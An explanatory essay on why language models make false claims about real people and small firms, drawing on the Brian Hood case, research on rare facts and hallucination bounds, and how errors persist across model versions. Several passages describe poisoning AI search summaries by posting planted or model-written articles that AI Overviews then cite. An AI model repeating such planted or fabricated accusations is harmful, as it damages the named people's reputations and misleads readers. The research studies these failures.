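# Correcting False AI Claims About Real People and Small Organisations

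## What kinds of false claims models make about people and organisations

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and behind AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When people ask them about other people, firms and charities, some of the answers are false. Many of the errors are trivial, but some answers falsely state that a person has a criminal record or that a business has been sued. Such claims are harder to correct than a newspaper's because there is no single text to amend. The program writes each answer afresh, and the company behind it regularly replaces the program with a new version.

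### Brian Hood and the bribery case

Brian Hood, an Australian, was the subject of what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT. In 2005 Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer owned by the country's central bank. He discovered and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials to win contracts. Sands (2023), in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, notes that he won praise for "showing tremendous courage". Prosecutors never charged him with anything.

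By early 2023 Hood was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in the scandal. Kelly (2023), in *Ground-breaking AI defamation case*, lists ChatGPT's claims, which were that he had been accused of bribing officials in Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam between 1999 and 2005, had pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting, and had received 30 months in prison.

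On 21 March 2023 Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", a formal letter listing the errors and giving the company 28 days to fix them or face a possible lawsuit. Hood later told The Courier, a newspaper in his state, that even working out whom to write to was difficult. OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders it replied, aggressively by his account, and relied on a small disclaimer on its website about accuracy. Meanwhile, Hood took the story to the press. ChatGPT did not give the false version to everyone who asked. Above the Law (2023) reports that when the technology site Ars Technica tested it, ChatGPT replied that Hood "has not served any prison time".

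Accounts differ on how Hood's dispute with OpenAI ended. Hood told The Courier that OpenAI corrected his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message when anyone asked about his past. That limited the harm, and therefore the damages he could expect, so he could not justify spending tens of thousands of dollars on a trial. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that OpenAI had "quietly settled" a lawsuit, and that Hood's lawyer confirmed an agreement to remove the content. But Gizmodo Australia quotes Hood as saying "I did not launch court action", and he is the better source on that point. An agreement without a lawsuit would fit both accounts.

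By Hood's account, OpenAI used rectification in the newer version, replacing the false statement with a true one, and suppression in the older version, where users got nothing. Why a company might treat two versions differently depends on how these systems work.

### From training text to answer

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to compute the probability of each word (strictly, each word fragment) that could come next in a text. The software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the web, books and other sources, and shift the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. The training text stops at a date called the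 training cutoff, and the weights stay fixed once training ends.

*Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client memorandum from the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, concludes that these models generate text rather than look it up, although they sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A model has no entry for Brian Hood that an engineer could correct, because whatever it encodes about him is spread across weights that are also used for other subjects. The software also picks among probable words, so the same question can produce different answers at different times, which may fully explain the Ars Technica result.

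After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model with a smaller round of training on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers. This also changes the model's weights, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

A new version usually has new weights, from a fresh or continued training run, under the same product name. In March 2023, the American law professor Eugene Volokh thought he was testing GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, but found that he had been using its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He describes what happened in *Large Libel Models*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. GPT-4 did not repeat the false criminal conviction that GPT-3.5 had produced, but it still tended to make this kind of error. When he asked it for at least six real crimes by law professors, with newspaper quotations, at least four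 of the six items it returned seemed entirely bogus.

A company can change the other layers between the weights and the user without any training. System instructions are text that the company places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. In retrieval, software searches the web when the user asks a question, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The weights still generate the answer word by word, even when the software has found the right page. An output filter is separate software that checks the answer and blocks it if it contains a listed name or claim. The error message in Hood's case appears to have come from a filter, and the newer version's corrected answers probably came from new weights.

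### Four kinds of error

If an answer contains the false claim "X did P", the kind of error depends on what the sources contain. The sources are the training text and any pages the software fetched for the question.

| Kind of error | What the sources contain |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing that links X to P, and nobody else whose history P was |
| Conflation | "Y did P", which is true, where Y is another person or organisation |
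| Repetition of a false source | "X did P", which was false when someone wrote it |
| Once-true statement | "X did P" or "X is P", which was true when someone wrote it and no longer is |

The distinction matters for repair. With a false source there is a page that somebody can correct. With a fabrication there is none.

*Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) reports that ChatGPT produced a sexual harassment claim against its author, the law professor Jonathan Turley. The claim was set on a 2018 student trip to Alaska that never took place, and placed him at a university where he has never taught. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. In his test, Volokh asked what a man he calls R.R. had been accused of. The answer began accurately, saying that Volokh and a coauthor had publicly accused R.R. of a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud. It then added a guilty plea in 2019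 and three years of probation, for which Volokh could find no record. When he asked for the source, the next answer moved the plea to 2018 and added a count of identity theft. When he asked for quotations, he got three, with dates, attributed to the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post, and he could find none of them. According to its own output, the model had no web search, so the false claims came from its weights. Answers in these cases often begin with something true, which makes the false claims more believable. Hood called the answers about him a "weird cocktail" of fact and fiction, and the answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen correctly gave his home town and number of sons, according to Fortune (2025).

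Conflation can come from the weights or from retrieval. A summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine used material from web pages to join the biography of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, to that of a convicted terrorist with nearly the same name. Hood's case is probably a conflation with some fabrication added. He told Kelly that no site anywhere contained such allegations against him, but several details match other parties in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Chronology Events related to charges against Note Printing Australia and Securency*. Securency, a sister company of Hood's employer, Note Printing Australia, pleaded guilty over bribes in Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, the same countries as in ChatGPT's version. Note Printing Australia pleaded guilty over Indonesia, Malaysia and Nepal. Two men in the case received sentences of two years and six months, which matches ChatGPT's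 30 months. Securency's former chief financial officer pleaded guilty to false accounting, and Hood had held the same post at Note Printing Australia. This is an inference from matching details, not a trace through the model, but the matches are hard to attribute to chance. Some of the claim fits nobody, though. No one in the chronology pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting, and the court released at least one of the two men, and apparently both, on a recognisance, a formal promise of good behaviour.

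Models repeat false sources mostly during retrieval. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. "Poisoned" here means that false material had got into the sources the summaries draw on. False pages also enter training text, and a model can then repeat the error without searching. The false source may itself be a model's output. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) begins with a clickbait site that quoted Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic, on whether an artificial Hagrid might replace the actor in the Harry Potter films. He had never spoken to the site, which also placed him at Cambridge. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model made up the quotation. If they are right, a model's fabrication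 is now on a web page, and any model that fetches the page can repeat it.

Claims that were once true usually come from training text that ends too early or from old pages brought up by retrieval. In the Australian bribery case, for example, four former employees of Note Printing Australia faced prosecution for years, until the country's High Court permanently stopped the prosecutions after a hearing in May 2018. An answer that the four face charges today would be false, but based on sources that were accurate when published.

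Lawyers have classified these errors differently. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an early and much-cited article on liability for AI output, Eugene Volokh emphasised false allegations that models invent, "complete with invented quotes and invented newspaper articles". By June 2026 he had counted nine American lawsuits, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) he distinguished hallucination, the merging of documents about similarly named people, and summaries that overstate what a real document contains. A law firm's list, in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024), includes juxtaposition, hallucination, omission and misquotation. Juxtaposition is another name for conflation, and a misquotation is often a small fabrication. Omission, where a missing fact makes a true statement misleading, has no row of its own in the table above. It is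 closest to the once-true statement, since "prosecutors charged him" remains accurate after the case collapses but misleads readers who aren't told about the collapse. These lists classify errors by what is wrong with the finished text, which is what a court needs, but classifying them by source is more useful to someone who has to find where an error came from.

### Where the definitions strain

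A model can conflate two people who share a name. Suppose a user asks about John Smith the plumber and the model answers "John Smith went to prison in 2015", which is true of a different John Smith. The claim becomes a conflation when it is tied to the plumber, either by a detail in the answer, such as his trade or town, or by the question itself. A careful answer would mention that several people have that name.

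A spent conviction is one that a person no longer has to disclose by law after enough years without a new offence. An answer that mentions it contains none of the four kinds of error, because the conviction happened. The person may still have a good legal claim to have it left out, but the claim is for suppression rather than rectification, since there is no false statement to correct. If an appeal court has quashed the conviction, however, an answer that presents the person as guilty counts as a once-true statement.

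The definitions and the law differ on rumours reported as rumours. "Some websites claim that X took bribes" can be accurate about the websites and still be ruinous to X. Binns and Edwards write that under English libel law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its first author. Courts have applied similar reasoning to machines. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, describes a German who won a suit against Google after its autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name, even though autocomplete reflects what other people have typed. It makes sense to judge an answer by the claim a reader will take away. If the rumour is false and the answer doesn't indicate this, it belongs with repetition of a false source.

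The hardest case is a summary that misstates a correct page. The US securities regulator, the SEC, accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled against him on registration but declined to decide the fraud question without a trial, and he then settled without admitting anything. Answers from Google's AI and from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, said a federal court had found fraud. Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that "according to the SEC" seems quite true of the sample he prints, but that the words about a court ruling seem to be incorrect. The false part appears in no source, so by the table it is a fabrication, though a narrow one. It arises when the model writes its summary, so correcting the page, which was already right, would not help.

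A citation in an AI answer does not show whether an error came from the cited source. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports an allegation, so far unproven, that an AI Overview described the author James Keene as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Someone has to check the cited page before classifying an error as a repetition.

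### Low-profile entities

A low-profile entity is a person or organisation about which few reliable texts exist, in the training data or on the web. Wealth and importance do not matter. A large family firm that avoids the press can be low-profile, and so can a judge. The term also differs from "private figure" in American defamation law, which is a legal status that affects how much fault a claimant must prove. Hood was a borderline case because he held public office, but the bribery case had left far more text about the scandal than about him. Most low-profile entities are clearer cases, such as tradespeople, small charities, or the two Munich publishers that AI Overviews falsely linked to scams, according to Jacqueline So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

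Little-known people and small organisations are badly placed to learn of an error. Many users ask about celebrities, and some recognise false answers and complain in public. The few who ask about a small firm are likely to be customers, lenders or job applicants, who may go elsewhere without saying why. Hood, a mayor, heard about the false claim from his constituents. Checking for oneself can miss an error because answers vary. If a false claim appears in one answer out of ten, and each answer is independent of the others, a person who asks five times has a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of never seeing it.

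A little-known person will find it even harder to outweigh the error. Readers will doubt a claim that a famous actor is in prison and can find many pages that contradict it, but the false answer may be all they see about a plumber. Publicity helped Hood. OpenAI changed its product after the press coverage, and Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, thought the attention had gone some way towards repairing Hood's reputation. A private person is unlikely to make international headlines and might reasonably not want to, since each article would repeat the accusation alongside their name. When Volokh wrote up his test, he printed R.R.'s initials instead of his name so that Google searches for the man would not bring up the falsehoods.

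## Why models err most about people and organisations with little written about them

Models make more errors about little-known people and organisations. Training adjusts a model's weights thousands of times in favour of a fact that appears in thousands of documents, but very few times for a fact that appears in only one, among a vast number of other adjustments. The model later reproduces the common fact reliably. When asked for the rare one, it can still produce a fluent sentence of the right form, but the content is often wrong.

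### How repetition affects recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant documents. They ran name-recognition software over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training text of several openly available models, to record which people, places and things each document mentions. For each question in two large sets of factual questions, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

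The count is rough because only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers sampled contained enough to answer the question, so a count of ten may mean three or four documents that state the fact. To check whether questions about rare things are simply harder, the researchers looked at how people did on the same questions with the background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents but hardly moved on those that had only ever had a few, because the model was already bad at them. This experiment is the best evidence that repetition causes recall.

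For the rarest facts, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone did not predict whether the model would answer correctly. The person and the fact had to appear together. A person's name can therefore often appear online while a particular fact about them is rare. Brian Hood's role in exposing the bribery may have been such a fact.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The paper used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15 per cent, one with 20 billion scored 16 per cent, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. Extra size helped mostly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers looked like guesses. Models could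 often work out a nationality from a name, and when a question had few likely answers they tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Such guessing produces believable errors about a little-known person, because the model fills in whatever is typical of people with that sort of name or job.

These results are from 2022, so the percentages may not hold for current products. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need a quadrillion weights or more to do well on rare facts, but developers have since cut error rates by other means as well as by making models larger. Models still seem to do worse on rare facts than on common ones. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on using retrieval to answer rare questions, starts from the premise that even very large models recall rare facts poorly and mix them up with more popular ones, though it relies on studies from 2023 and 2024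 for both points. Mixing up facts in this way is one way that models come to conflate people or organisations.

Overall scores can conceal this gap. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) identifies this problem in existing evaluation practices. Suppose 95 per cent of a test's questions concern well-known subjects. A model that answers 99 per cent of those correctly, but only 40 per cent of the rest, would score 96 per cent overall.

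### The once-seen-fact bound

A larger training set does not solve the problem by itself, because more text also brings in more facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". The theorem is about base models, which have been through the main training run but no fine-tuning. It applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a pattern, so it covers birthdays but not sums.

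The argument depends on calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. The main training run pushes a model towards calibration. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would make it better at predicting the training text, and training tends to make such improvements.

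Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty famous people have 16 statements each, 800 in total, and another 200 people have one each. So 20 per cent of the statements are about people whose birthday is stated only once.

If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the birthday in it appears nowhere else. This is the idea behind an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953: the share of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If people ask the model about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 per cent of their questions will concern someone whose birthday does not appear in the text. For those people the model has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It could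 avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but text that brings up a birthday nearly always gives the date. A calibrated base model imitates the text, so it gives a date too and gets about 20 per cent of all its answers wrong.

The exact version, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With a billion statements, perfect calibration and s at 20 per cent, the bound is about 18.9 per cent. With a million statements it falls to about 7.7 per cent, and with the 1,000 in the example it is uninformative, so 20 per cent is a good approximation only for very large collections.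 Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly s, so this argument cannot show that the rate must be higher.

The bound uses the number of people mentioned once to estimate how many others the text never mentions, and the unavoidable errors fall on those others. A model could in principle memorise all 200 of the birthdays that appear once, so the bound doesn't mean it must get them wrong. Real models do worse than this, since BLOOM often failed on facts that had appeared several times.

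Even a training set as big as the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work to remove duplicate documents, and that in many kinds of data the share of one-off items stays about the same however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats. Much of the information online about a parish charity or a two-person building firm probably appears only once too.

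### What the bound assumes and what fine-tuning changes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that every possible answer is equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text is flawed or facts can be worded in several ways.

The assumption that all answers are equally likely matters more for damaging claims than for birthdays, because most people have no convictions. A calibrated model could answer "no" whenever someone asks whether a stranger has a criminal record, and it would usually be right. The bound is also no use for yes-or-no questions, because with only one wrong answer the term 2/m equals 2 and the right-hand side is negative. It fits the details of an accusation much better. When Volokh asked what R.R. had been accused of, the question presupposed an accusation. ChatGPT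 then made up the plea, the year and the sentence, which are arbitrary facts with many possible values.

There are also technical objections. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one general form of the 2023 bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually sets no meaningful limit, unless we also assume something about how probable the unseen facts are. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the once-seen share relates to errors in actual models. Errors depended on both the once-seen share and the degree of miscalibration, but the coefficients varied so much with the model and the data that they reported only the general pattern. So the once-seen share helps explain which subjects models get wrong, but nobody can use it to predict a particular chatbot's error rate.

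The bound also doesn't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never errs, but it isn't calibrated in their sense. Fine-tuning can move a model partway towards this behaviour. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before fine-tuning and less well calibrated afterwards, as the theory would predict if fine-tuning also reduced false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning achieves less than it could, partly because most of the tests on which developers compete give no credit for answering "I don't know".

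"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives examples of errors that models were still making in May 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, another DeepSeek model and Meta's Llama, answering without a web search, each gave a wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Kalai is a well-published computer scientist, and most people have left much less for a model to learn from.

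The theory does not explain every fabrication. Articles and books usually appear many times in training text, in citations and catalogues, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that limited room in the model's weights may be one cause. By the same reasoning, the bound does not explain the non-existent Washington Post articles that ChatGPT cited against Turley and R.R.

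### How a half-familiar name gets an answer

If fine-tuning teaches a model to decline some questions, the model must have some internal way to tell the names it can answer about from the rest. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1, all fairly small models. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate signals, to see what differed between known and unknown subjects.

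Two signals stood out, one active almost only on known names and the other almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of subject. The "unknown" signal responded to Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers then changed the signals while the fine-tuned version of the smaller Gemma model was asked 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce that signal made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal had a smaller effect, but still made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

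The researchers had found both signals in the base model, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore appears to connect an existing signal about what the model can answer to declining, rather than create that signal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in the company's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is on by default for any question, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan switches it off. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the circuit stayed on and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

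This can also go wrong without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the name may still switch off the default refusal, and the model then invents a plausible answer. Recognition depends largely on the name, while recall depends on how often the name and the particular fact appeared together in the training text. Half-familiar names are therefore especially risky. Someone who never appears in the training text may be safer than a local mayor, a witness in a famous trial or a plumber who shares his name with a footballer. This explanation would fit Hood's case, though nobody has traced the circuits behind the answers about him.

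The evidence for this mechanism is good but narrow. Ferrando and colleagues made models refuse or invent answers by changing the signals, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But they did not test private people or companies, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short questions. Newer and larger models may also be better at distinguishing between recognising a name and knowing a fact about it.

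### Measured error rates about people

Developers publish many test scores, but few concern people. The main figures from OpenAI appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which four Canadian privacy regulators carried out. One set comes from PersonQA, an OpenAI test that asks for publicly accessible facts about individuals and aims to draw out false answers. Without web search, accuracy ranged from 15.5 per cent for GPT-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, to 70 per cent for GPT-4.5, and averaged 41 per cent across the models tested. These scores do not measure how often the models made something up, because a model that declines to answer also gets no credit.

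More recent reported error rates are much lower. OpenAI had GPT-5-Thinking write short biographies, with prompts such as "Tell me a bio of Samuel Oboh", and reported an error rate of 1.0 per cent with web browsing and 3.7 per cent without. On a second test, with questions such as "Who is Xochitl Gomez?", the rates were 0.8 and 1.4 per cent. OpenAI reported that the model made less than a fifth as many factual errors across these tests as its earlier model o3.

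The two sets of numbers measure different things, so the move from 41 per cent accuracy to 3.7 per cent error isn't all progress. PersonQA asks for a particular fact, whereas a model writing a biography can choose what to mention and keep to what is well documented. The biography test, FActScore, also splits each text into single claims and checks them one at a time, so its error rate is per claim. If a biography contains 30 claims and errors are independent, a 3.7 per cent rate means a 68 per cent chance of at least one error. At 1.0 per cent the chance is 26 per cent. Most such errors will be harmless, such as a wrong year, but the rate counts them the same as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime.

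The system cards of 2026, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show mixed attention to this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven most important points about the launch's safety, which cover matters such as cyberattacks, attempts to get round safeguards, and monitoring. None is about factual accuracy. The card also reports that OpenAI filtered the training data to reduce personal information. That should make the model less likely to reveal true private details, but it does not in itself stop it from inventing false ones.

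The online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1 per cent of questions in a multilingual test of factual knowledge and answered "Unsure" to 55.2 per cent. This suggests that a recent model can often decline to answer when it lacks the answer, though the test is not about people.

### Who the tests leave out

None of these tests was designed to cover private people or small firms. The Canadian regulators describe the people in the GPT-5 biography prompts as "notable figures", and PersonQA relies on publicly accessible facts. Among the research datasets, Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question for which they found no matching document, and even the most obscure subjects in PopQA have a Wikidata entry. A sole trader with a two-page website has less written about them than the subjects of any of these tests. If errors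 keep rising as documents get scarcer, the published rates understate the risk for such people by an unknown amount.

When the regulators asked OpenAI how accurate its earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were about individuals, the company first referred them to an outside study of how often models add false material when summarising a document. After further questions, it confirmed that it had never made a general assessment of the two models' accuracy about people.

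The company also told the regulators that personal information about private individuals was unlikely to appear in answers, because such people occur so rarely in the training data. That is a reasonable argument about leaks of true information, but rarity makes false information more likely because the model has to guess. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners found examples of false statements about private individuals. In their own testing, ChatGPT also wrongly said that an academic had been part of a research project, and repeated the claim when they questioned it.

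A test on private people would be awkward to build because the testers would need the correct answers, and collecting verified facts about thousands of private individuals would intrude on their privacy. Volunteers and small firms could supply their own details. Testers could also ask about invented people and businesses, as Ferrando and colleagues did with Wilson Brown. Any specific claim about them is a fabrication, and nobody's reputation is at stake. But such a test would miss half-familiar names, which models may handle worst.

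## How an error survives retraining or comes back

Even after a company has dealt with a false claim, the claim may remain in the next version of the model or return months later in a search summary.

Persistence means that the same false claim continues in a later version or after an attempted fix. Recurrence means that it returns after it had stopped appearing. Details can change even within one version, as the date of R.R.'s invented guilty plea did, so both definitions need a rule for what counts as the same claim. The sensible rule is to compare the accusations and ignore dates and amounts. Under this rule, "fined £40,000" and "fined £25,000" are the same claim, but "fined" and "convicted of theft" are different claims.

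If a new version of a model stops claiming that someone was fined but alleges that they committed theft, a new error has replaced the old one. The victim is no better off, but the cause and the remedy may be different. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has brought cases against both Meta and Google over false statements by their models. Volokh notes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that the two cases involve different models and largely different falsehoods, so the Google errors are mostly not the Meta errors persisting. Starbuck alleges that Google's falsehoods went on for nearly two years, and OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026) names three of the company's systems, Bard, Gemini and Gemma. Only a claim-by-claim comparison would show how many of those falsehoods persisted and how many were replaced by new ones.

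A short run of answers can miss a claim by chance, so someone who checks before and after an update could easily conclude that the update removed the claim, or brought it back, when nothing had changed.

Output filters make the terms "persistence" and "recurrence" harder to apply. While a filter blocks a firm's name, users don't see the false claim, but the model may still produce it. If the filter is switched off and the claim reappears, users see a recurrence, although the error had persisted in the weights.

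No published study appears to have followed false claims about named people or firms from one model version to the next. The evidence comes from regulators' findings on how a company keeps data, individual disputes, and experiments with web search. The ways an error can persist or return through search are therefore much better documented than the ways it can do so through training, which are inferred mainly from how training works.

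### Old web pages in new models

A new version of a model may learn from the same pages as the old one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI had no retention schedule for the raw text it collects from public websites and kept it "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models. OpenAI said it kept the text to repeat training runs with known data and different settings, to examine how the data affected the results, and to improve its filters. The regulators pointed out that a collection built over many years probably includes pages that their owners have since removed or updated. If a newspaper corrects an article in 2024, a copy OpenAI took in 2022 still has the mistake.

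OpenAI has since adopted written criteria for keeping training data. When it no longer needs a dataset for training or for reproducing results, it moves the raw text to a locked archive and stops using it to develop models. It also says it now masks private information before training. These steps should make errors less likely to return through old data, though the company itself decides when a dataset is no longer needed.

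How much reused data matters depends on the kind of error. False statements on web pages are the simplest case. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. It argues that building larger models does not by itself solve the problem, since they get better at predicting the training text, including its mistakes. Training a new version on the old text does not by itself solve it either.

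Conflations can survive even if a developer removes every false page, because a model can produce them from accurate ones. In Brian Hood's case, for example, the accurate reports of other parties' guilty pleas belong in the training data, and a new model can again attribute those pleas to him.

A purely fabricated claim has no source in the training data. A new version trained on the same data still lacks the facts, so it may well guess again, but arbitrary details are likely to come out differently. A new false claim is therefore more likely than a repeat of the old one, unless the old one is the kind of claim models typically generate about people in that job or situation.

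### Reports that repeat the falsehood

Disputing a false claim creates new text that repeats it. After Hood complained, news articles around the world printed his name near "30 months in prison". Court papers also repeat the claim, because a defamation complaint such as James Keene's against Google has to set out the statement it objects to. Repetition helps models recall a claim, so the next model could learn the accusation from this text.

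But the articles also explain that the accusation is false, and a model that learns from the whole passage should learn that too. Hood says the newer ChatGPT described his role correctly, so the publicity did no obvious harm in his case. A firm that has only one newspaper article about it is in a weaker position, particularly if other sites copy the headline without the explanation.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, has started to collect some. Before it publishes an article, a reporter puts a neutral question about the claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, partly to see how the organisation's corrections affect the answers. The models made multiple errors in these tests, such as treating a fake council poster as official. The same method would work for false claims about small firms, but someone would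 have to record the answers before the first correction appeared.

### Model-written pages and synthetic data

A model's false answer can also end up on a web page, as may have happened with the invented quotation attributed to Reuben Binns, and reach later models from there. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the blogger lilyraynyc argues that AI search treats repetition as consensus, whether or not anyone at the sites repeating a claim has checked it. In January 2026 the blogger published an AI-written article about a Google update that never happened, to test whether AI Overviews would present it as fact, and was alarmed by the results.

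In a larger controlled experiment, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) drafted articles on made-up topics with ChatGPT, edited them by hand and posted them on public websites. Each article contained distinctive names, phrases or numbers that had not appeared anywhere before. AI search products then cited the articles and repeated some of the invented details.

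Synthetic training data, which is text that one model writes to train another, could pass on an error even if no web page contains it. If an older model writes practice questions and answers about accountancy firms, the newer model trains on its mistakes. Users' conversations could also pass on errors. OpenAI uses some of them for training, after filtering out personal identifiers, and stores them for up to three years. A conversation that repeats a false claim could pass it to a later model if the filter misses the name. Nobody appears to have measured whether either source passes on errors about individuals, and developers have good reasons to check synthetic text before using it.

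### Fixes that stay with one version, and copies that miss them

When OpenAI confirms that its model has given false information about someone, it may fine-tune the model to correct the error. This changes only that model's weights, so a new version trained from scratch lacks the correction, and the developer has to apply it again. The same is true of model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights. A version made by continued training starts with the correction, although later training can partly undo it.

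If fine-tuning does not work, OpenAI adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist. The list is separate from the model's weights, so it is easier to move to a new version. But the error remains in the model, so the claim can return if the company drops the entry or launches a product that does not use the list.

Fixes do not always reach older models either. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had applied its newer privacy and accuracy measures only to the models after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

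*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined Google's results for 1,508 queries on baby care and pregnancy, and found that some results pages contained an AI Overview in their code but hid it from the user. If a false summary about a firm disappears from the screen, the firm's owner therefore cannot assume that Google has corrected it.

The fix may not reach other copies of the model. OpenAI sells access to its models to businesses, which build them into their own products. The regulators describe the blocklist as working on ChatGPT's prompts and answers, and they left these customers' applications out of their investigation. A lender's or recruiter's software could therefore still give a false answer about a firm whose name is blocked in ChatGPT.

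Errors are even harder to correct in a model whose weights anyone can download. Abdullahi and Alleyne (2025), in *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim*, reported that Google removed its open model Gemma after Senator Marsha Blackburn accused it of spreading defamatory claims and made-up news links. Removing a model from a company's own service doesn't change the copies already on other people's computers. Those copies keep the same weights, and so can repeat the same errors, for as long as anyone runs them.

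### Returning through search

Search can bring back a false claim that the model no longer produces from its weights alone. The software may fetch a page that contains the error, or the model may misread an accurate page.

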